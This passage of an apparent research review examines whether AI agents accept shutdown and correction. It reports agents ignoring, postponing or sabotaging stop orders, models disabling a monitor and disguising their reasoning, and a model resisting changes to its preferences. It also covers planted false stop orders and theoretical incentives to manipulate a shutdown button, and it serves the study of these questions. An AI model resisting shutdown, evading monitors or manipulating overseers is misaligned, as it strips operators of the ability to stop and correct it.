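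| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The second and third rows are what we would expect if persistence at a task also leads agents to keep working after an order to stop. In one case, Kimi checked a scheduled shutdown, learned that it was genuine, and still postponed it because the finished repair had not been submitted. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6 per cent in the first tenth of the record to 6.1 per cent in the last, and across the models, claims to be nearly finished became more common towards the end.

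Other responses look more like misunderstandings. After the budget warning, Kimi took the order to stop as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, almost half of the labelled failures after a plain stop instruction came from agents that accepted the order and then chose the wrong command. These failures are still a problem for anyone relying on the agent to stop, but the agents weren't treating the order as an obstacle.

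The agents' reasons for not complying also changed with the wording of the order. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 71 per cent of non-compliant responses when the order cited a failure elsewhere, and prioritised the task in 48 per cent when it cited a scheduled shutdown. A single fixed drive to finish the task would not produce this pattern by itself.

Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels record what agents said and do not establish why they acted. For example, Qwen accounted for most of the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench, but few of these responses used the signature check that could have resolved the suspicion. Qwen may have treated the check as part of the deception, or its suspicion may have had little to do with why it continued.

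### Doubt about who is asking

If agents resist because they doubt the sender, confirming the signature should help. On SWE-chat, agents received this confirmation in 73.6 per cent of tests, and those tests produced 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses. This implies non-compliance rates of about 1.1 per cent after confirmation and 2.0 per cent without it. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench, the rates were 1.8 and 28.7 per cent. However, the agents chose whether to check, and those already willing to stop may have been more likely to check.

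Biyani and colleagues also ran tests with no trusted operator and no signature check, using the same six requests on the two benchmarks. Their published rates for the two conditions aren't quite comparable, because they counted replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as empty ones, as non-compliance only in the tests without the check. The first two columns below therefore count every reply that was not a stop. The last column comes from a third test, in which the researchers planted a false request in data that the agent read during its task, so stopping was a mistake.

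| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

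Without the check, six of the seven models stopped less often. DeepSeek stopped much more often, perhaps because the check had given it more chances to produce an invalid reply. Doubt about the sender could explain why the other six stopped less often, but removing the check also removed the notice that a trusted operator might send such requests. Fable 5 kept working after 70 per cent of the budget warnings but after only 4 per cent of the overseer's emergency halts, although neither kind of message included proof of who sent it.

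The models that best obeyed real orders to stop tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check where a request comes from trade one failure, ignoring real orders, for the other, obeying false ones. A simple thermostat can't avoid this trade-off, since it cannot tell a turn of its dial from a false sensor reading. Language-model agents seem to do better. The false orders, planted inside the data, always used the overseer's emergency halt. When the same halt arrived as a real request without a signature check, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped in all 50 tests and Fable 5 in 48, yet they ignored at least 27 of the 32 planted copies. They presumably told the two apart by position, because the real request came after the data. Gemini obeyed the halt in both places.

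### Noticing an order and obeying it

An agent may also fail to stop because it doesn't notice the order. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check a server's health and summarise what they found. After the first or second command, an order to halt appeared either in the server's output or as a message in the conversation. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work.

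When the order to stop appeared in the server's output, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o ever mentioned it. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but carried on, typically finishing the job before saying that someone had asked them to stop. This is fairly good evidence of task persistence, because the models had noticed the message and were not generally unwilling to obey such notices. In another experiment, a notice told them before they began that automated access was prohibited, and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15.

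The samples are small, and the result doesn't hold for every model. In the same server test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the output. The agents also lacked the special command for stopping that was available in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, which may account for part of the difference in rates.

Munirathinam then tried a method that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, in which a program outside the model ended the session when it detected the order. This worked in all 120 runs, as any functioning program of this kind would. Without this program, six models stopped in a total of 28 of 120 runs on the same task, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini runs.

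Agents can persist against technical limits too. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for very long tasks often kept trying to get past restrictions when earlier models would have stopped.

### A conflict between instructions

The best-known evidence of shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Several models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. Munirathinam reports that they did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

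In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied at once in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. The team counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so most of the other runs may have been harmless. When the team told the model beforehand that a shutdown might come and to allow it, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance reached 100 per cent, and stayed there even when the team said that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run with the clearer instructions.

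The team concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions took priority. In a control test, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and the model always complied. This supports the team's conclusion, but an agent that resisted shutdown only to finish its task would also have complied.

One critic thought the earlier instructions had been clear enough, arguing that someone told during a maths quiz to let anyone take their pen wouldn't be expected to hide it. The DeepMind team replied that the model often treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. The model had raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. Palisade's attempts at clearer wording had not eliminated resistance in every model, and the DeepMind team confirmed that those versions worked less well than its own.

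Neel Nanda, who worked on the analysis, distinguished two reasons for resisting. A model may resist because it has a task to do now and a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the first reason, together with a habit of following instructions, fully explained the results, though he didn't rule out the second. Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task and said they had never claimed otherwise. (In 2026, Potter and colleagues studied "peer preservation", which concerns the survival of other models.)

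Critics answered that avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task is worrying enough. Almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model could conclude in each new session that it should avoid one, without caring about survival. The persistence criterion doesn't require a wish to survive either.

Nanda replied, much as Christiano had to Soares, that if people can set a model's goals in each session, they can also tell it that stopping comes first. The DeepMind results show that this worked in one environment, with an instruction that named shutdown. People on both sides of the exchange doubted that a general instruction to follow the user's intentions would have been enough in that environment. Operators who rely on instructions may therefore have to foresee each kind of interference they want the agent to accept.

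## Is accepting correction at odds with goal pursuit?

A system can be goal-directed in the sense of persistence and still be corrigible, because the disturbances it persists through need not include an operator's order to stop. A designer could also write the order into the goal, so that a delivery robot aims to deliver its parcel unless its dispatcher has called it off by radio. After such an order, the robot meets its goal by standing still. It may also repair a broken radio, because without a working one it can't tell whether it should still be delivering.

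Some researchers accept this but call corrigibility "anti-natural". They mean that it conflicts with whatever makes a system good at reaching its goals, so training a system to be more capable will tend to remove its corrigibility.

### The case that corrigibility is anti-natural

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible system must stop on command and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible. Soares and colleagues expect a capable agent to resist correction by default, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and keeps the same goal.

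Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in online supplements to their 2025 book, parts of which appear in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They imagine a pill that makes people want to commit murder. Most people would refuse to take it, even though they might enjoy murdering afterward, because they object to the murders themselves and not just to how committing them would feel. Likewise, an AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible would refuse a change of goal because it would expect fewer cubes as a result. It needs no separate desire to protect its goal.

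Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that solving hard problems means finding routes that nobody planned for, and that an AI good at this can also find routes around its developers' safeguards, as Soares had argued in 2023. Developers can try to make an exception for people who correct the AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the exception to be fragile. Training might also produce behaviour that only looks corrigible in tests and goes wrong as the AI becomes more capable. They conclude that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably destroy at least one of the two qualities.

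Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalising the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its off switch. They argue that the agent would still benefit from changing the programmers' minds, and so would search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

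An agent's goal determines whether it has a reason to resist correction. The robot whose goal includes the dispatcher's decision would gain nothing by ignoring her. Soares and colleagues tried to write such a goal for an agent that plans ahead, using the simplest correction they could think of, a shutdown button.

### A shutdown button in numbers

In the model, the agent acts once, its programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets the value of its task. If they do, it gets a fixed value for shutting down. The agent always chooses the action with the highest average value.

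Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can try to dissuade them, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either effort lowers the value of the task by 1. If shutting down is worth 5, doing neither is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and dissuading the programmers is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The table shows this case and four others, with the agent's best option in bold.

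| Value of task | Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Dissuade | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5.5 | **9.5** |
| 14 | 10 | 12 | **12.7** | 10.3 |

When the task is worth 10, the agent dissuades the programmers from pressing the button if the payoff for a press is below 7.75 and provokes them into pressing it if the payoff is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for any manipulation of this kind. Between the thresholds, the agent leaves the button alone only because manipulating the programmers lowers its utility. If it didn't, the thresholds would meet at 10, and any other payoff would give the agent a reason to interfere. An agent that has an incentive to get the button pressed can be as dangerous as one that has an incentive to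 prevent it, because it might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

The last two rows show why a well-chosen payoff can stop working when the task's value changes. A payoff of 10 balances a task worth 10, but if a setback lowers the task's value to 6, the agent provokes the programmers, and if luck raises it to 14, the agent dissuades them.

A designer could set the payoff for shutting down equal to what the agent expects from continuing its task. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI might take control of the detonator, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to whether the detonator was triggered. In the example, an indifferent agent would get 6 for shutting down when its task was worth 6, and 14 when its task was worth 14. It would then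 have nothing to gain from interfering with the button, and doing so would leave it worse off.

Making an agent indifferent to whether its switch is pressed solves only part of the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the agent to want the switch to keep working. If a press makes no difference to the agent's score, the agent has no reason to repair a broken switch. Steven Byrnes mentions this weakness in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*.

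Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stranger failure. Suppose that when the programmers press the button, the agent receives the average value of its task over all the cases in which they don't press it. The task is an experiment that is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 10, or fail, which is worth 2, so the average is 6. If the agent arranges to frighten its programmers into pressing the button after every failure, only successes remain among the cases without a press. The average then rises to 10, and the agent receives 10 whether the experiment succeeds or fails.

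### Deferring out of uncertainty

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want. The best-known model of this is the off-switch game, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) summarises. If an agent is trying to serve a person's interests but doesn't know exactly what they are, it will accept shutdown, because the person's request is evidence that stopping is best.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if the agent's overseer would approve of it and −10 if she wouldn't, and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she always knows the right answer and asking reduces the value by 0.5, then asking first and acting only if she approves is worth 5.5. But once the agent is 99 per cent sure that she would approve, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking first only 9.4. The agent therefore asks only while it is uncertain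 enough about her answer.

What the agent is uncertain about also matters. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is sure it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how. It might find out which drugs work best, then resist anyone who tried to stop it giving them out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an assistant can have a reason to avoid shutdown when it and the person each know things the other doesn't. The paper also notes that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what the person wants, so an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase those payoffs may be doing something she would object to.

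### What the impossibility results assume

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a broader negative result. It concerns agents that maximise the discounted total of a single reward. Nayebi lists five requirements, which come from the 2015 paper: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent the request, doesn't cause it, builds only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursues its task. No single reward function meets all five in every environment that has three features:

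1. An "off" action ends everything, and the agent receives zero reward from then on.
2. The agent can tamper with its reward, so that every later step pays more than twice the largest genuine reward.
3. Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function gives them a positive score.

Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. An agent that works forever gets a total of at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Switching off gives 0, and tampering that earns a reward of 3 per step gives 30. The agent therefore won't switch itself off while it expects a positive reward from continuing, and it will tamper as soon as it can. To cover catastrophes, Nayebi adds a large reward that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophic state, so the best policy is to pass through that state.

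Nayebi's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Because "off" always gives zero reward, the designer can't balance the rewards. The agent also prefers tampering only if it treats the altered reward as its goal. An AI that judged the future by its present goal, like the one that wants titanium cubes, would have no reason to tamper. The result is a good argument against relying on a single number that the agent may be able to change, but it doesn't show that every goal-directed agent will resist correction.

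In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The first is that, under certain conditions, agents that prefer the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to cause one. The second suggests that any agent able to distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a press later.

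For example, suppose preventing a button press ten steps from now would be worth 5 to the agent at that point. If each step counts for half as much as the one before, preventing the press is worth about 0.005 now. If each step counts for 99 per cent as much, it is worth about 4.5. The patience that lets an agent carry out long projects therefore also makes it willing to give up more now to prevent the press.

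The generality of Thornley's results partly answers an objection that readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* raised against the 2015 results. They pointed out that people, companies and language models don't behave like ideal maximisers of expected utility, so we may learn little about real systems from theorems about such maximisers. A defender replied that Newton's theory of gravity is also incomplete, but nobody rejects its predictions for that reason. The comparison is weak, because we know where Newton's theory stops working but not where the expected-utility model does.

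*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about what agents learn. They assume that training determines an agent's behaviour only in situations it has already met, and that all reward functions consistent with its training are equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, and we swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of those other states, a sufficiently patient agent will no longer shut down. So with nine such states, at most one reward function in ten favours shutdown.

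Thorstad objects that agents don't learn like this. An AI that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. He is right that equal likelihood is implausible. But we can't infer from this how far obedience to one kind of stop order extends to other kinds, which is harder to predict than whether an AI will steal an unfamiliar kind of snake.

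### Preferences about more than the outcome

Byrnes thinks much of the difficulty comes from giving an AI preferences only about how the world ends up. People also care about what happens along the way. In his sketch, an AI that makes paperclips scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that cared only about who was in control at the end could seize power now and hand it back later. A plan to remove its own corrigibility would score poorly on control, so the AI would reject it.

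Byrnes admits that this AI would make fewer paperclips than one that wanted only paperclips. He also calls it an open question how the AI should apply the concept of being "in control" to unfamiliar situations. A commenter complained that the proposal was too abstract to criticise and asked him to state it mathematically.

Another commenter made the more damaging point that the 2015 paper had already defined utility over the whole sequence of actions and observations, not just the final state. Allowing preferences about more than the outcome is therefore not enough, because the agent with the shutdown button could have them and still interfere. Byrnes needs the AI to have learned the right idea of control and to give it enough weight. If the AI averages its two scores, a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh a loss of control.

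### Putting correction first

Nayebi deals with this trade-off by ranking objectives. The agent gets separate scores for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of importance. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that doing better at the task can't make up for failing to defer.

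Suppose the weights are 12, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which subtracts 24 points from the total. The truth score can rise by at most 2, the score for irreversible effects by 1 and the task score by 2. Together these add at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so the agent waits for approval.

The drawback is that the agent asks for approval before every action it can ask about. It also chooses whichever truthful, low-impact message best serves its task, given how its overseer is likely to respond. If the task score is wrong, the agent may choose true statements that lead the overseer to approve something harmful. Nayebi acknowledges that a corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything.

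For tasks with many steps, Nayebi's proof requires an agent to lose more immediately by acting without approval than it could gain later. Giving deference more weight can guarantee this only if each step counts for less than half as much as the one before, so that a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. For agents that give later rewards more weight, Nayebi proposes capping rewards. But a cap applied equally to every step would shrink the immediate loss along with the later gains, so it isn't clear that this helps.

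Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is practical.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise separates shutdown from the task by requiring the agent's preferences about each to be independent of its preferences about the other. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of a more important one, so no number of paperclips could justify blocking a shutdown.

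Max Harms went further in 2024 and proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, which he called "corrigibility as singular target". Such an AI would book a train or design a bridge only because its operators wanted it to, so a correction would not threaten any other goal. But it would also have no objection of its own to a harmful order. Hudson notes that people could redirect a corrigible AI from broadly beneficial goals to private ones, so someone has to decide who may correct it and how. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about training also applies, since developers who aim for corrigibility may get something that only resembles it.

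*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes the opposite, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, which would also warn people that it had become dangerously capable. However, an AI that can't switch itself off may manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the table's "Provoke" column. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

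### No preference about how long to run

In Thornley's later proposal, the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. A delivery robot designed this way prefers delivering two parcels in an hour to delivering one, but has no preference between working for one hour and working for two, however many parcels it could deliver in the second hour. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer run if it offered one extra parcel. The robot therefore has no reason to put effort into interfering with its off switch to get a longer run.

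Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to extend a run. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose almost evenly between the possible run lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this measure of success leaves out what the agent loses. Suppose a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent gets 100 by always pressing the button, and the gap grows with the number of coins available in the long run. Thorstad compares the first agent to someone who reasons that he is better off not paying tax whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that not paying affects whether he goes. His criticism is strongest for tasks in which the agent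 itself should keep the work going, for example by recharging its battery, if running flat counts as the end of the history.

Hudson objects on safety grounds that an agent that plans separately for each length will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, and so may prepare to keep operating after the command.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method lets the agent keep its goal but changes what it gets credit for. Suppose an agent has to reach a target by crossing a square that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can take a detour to press a button that disables these requests. Reaching the target directly is worth 10, and reaching it after the detour is worth 9.

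Hudson first lets the agent refuse a request without penalty. The agent then has no reason to take the detour, because it loses less by refusing. The designer estimates the value of each action assuming the agent refuses, and gives it that amount as reward whether it refuses or not. A small bonus for accepting, here 0.1, makes the agent prefer to accept.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
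|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Go directly and accept | 5 | **10.1** |
| Disable requests first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown on the way. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, and it doesn't look further ahead because the estimate already accounts for the future. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal that doesn't include preserving itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives.

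Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the changed goal instead, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, as intended, because the method is meant to stop a model from avoiding shutdown without changing the rest of its goal. The test shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but does not show that training would instil it.

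The method also makes the agent plan as though nobody will stop it, like the Q-learning robot that keeps entering the corridor where its operator turns it back. The agent may therefore start projects that it can't safely leave half-finished. Hudson accepts that an agent can do serious damage before a request arrives, or prevent a request by accident. The designer also has to penalize every other way of avoiding requests at least slightly, because the method doesn't discourage those that carry no penalty.

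### Asking for less

Thorstad thinks the requirements in the literature are too strict. He says that, for arguments about existential risk, an AI need only accept shutdown, and not prevent requests for it, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so even an AI that usually protected itself might have reason to accept shutdown.

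Thorstad also points out that Thornley's agents decide what to do about the button before anyone has asked them to shut down. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has picked up, but drops it when he tells it to. A shutdown request gives the agent evidence that something is going badly wrong. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it obeys. Such an agent breaks one of Thornley's conditions, which requires an agent to care only about the results of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself.

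These points weaken the claim that Thornley's theorems make catastrophe likely, but they rely on an agent that cares what people want, and the pessimists doubt that training will produce one. An AI could also meet the narrower requirement and still resist an order to cut its budget or change its task. If an AI wrongly believes that its plan is harmless, it will stop only if it gives its operator's warning more weight than its own judgement.

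### Does training for competence wear away the exception?

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that an ideal agent with such a design would be corrigible and still doubt that a trained one would be. The disagreement depends on whether selecting systems for competence weakens the exception that designers make for correction by operators.

Suppose a stop order arrives in one training run out of every 100, and a finished task scores 10. An agent that obeys scores nothing on the interrupted run and averages 9.9, while one that ignores the order averages 10. Training on task results alone would slightly favour ignoring orders. But if developers score the interrupted run at −10 whenever the agent keeps working, ignoring the order averages 9.8, and training favours obedience. Selection for competence therefore need not erode obedience to stop orders if developers test and score it. Kinds of correction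 that never came up in training are harder, because an agent's skill at getting round obstacles might generalise further than its obedience.

The evidence on this is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as they had long predicted capable AI would. A commenter replied that later work found similarly capable models that didn't resist. Others answered that capable models may recognise a staged test. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no safe test can reproduce the situation of an AI that could overpower people.

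They may be right about that, but then neither obedience nor resistance in today's models is much evidence about whether the claim is true.

An experiment could separate the effect of competence from other differences between models. Researchers would train several copies of one model on increasingly long and difficult tasks, including stop orders in the training of only some copies. At each stage, they would test every copy with kinds of correction new to all of them, in settings that looked like ordinary work and gave the agent a chance to prevent the correction in advance. If obedience fell steadily as skill rose, even among the copies trained with stop orders, this would support the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural. If those copies extended their obedience to new kinds of correction as readily as their skill to new obstacles, this would count against the claim, at least up to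 the level of ability tested.
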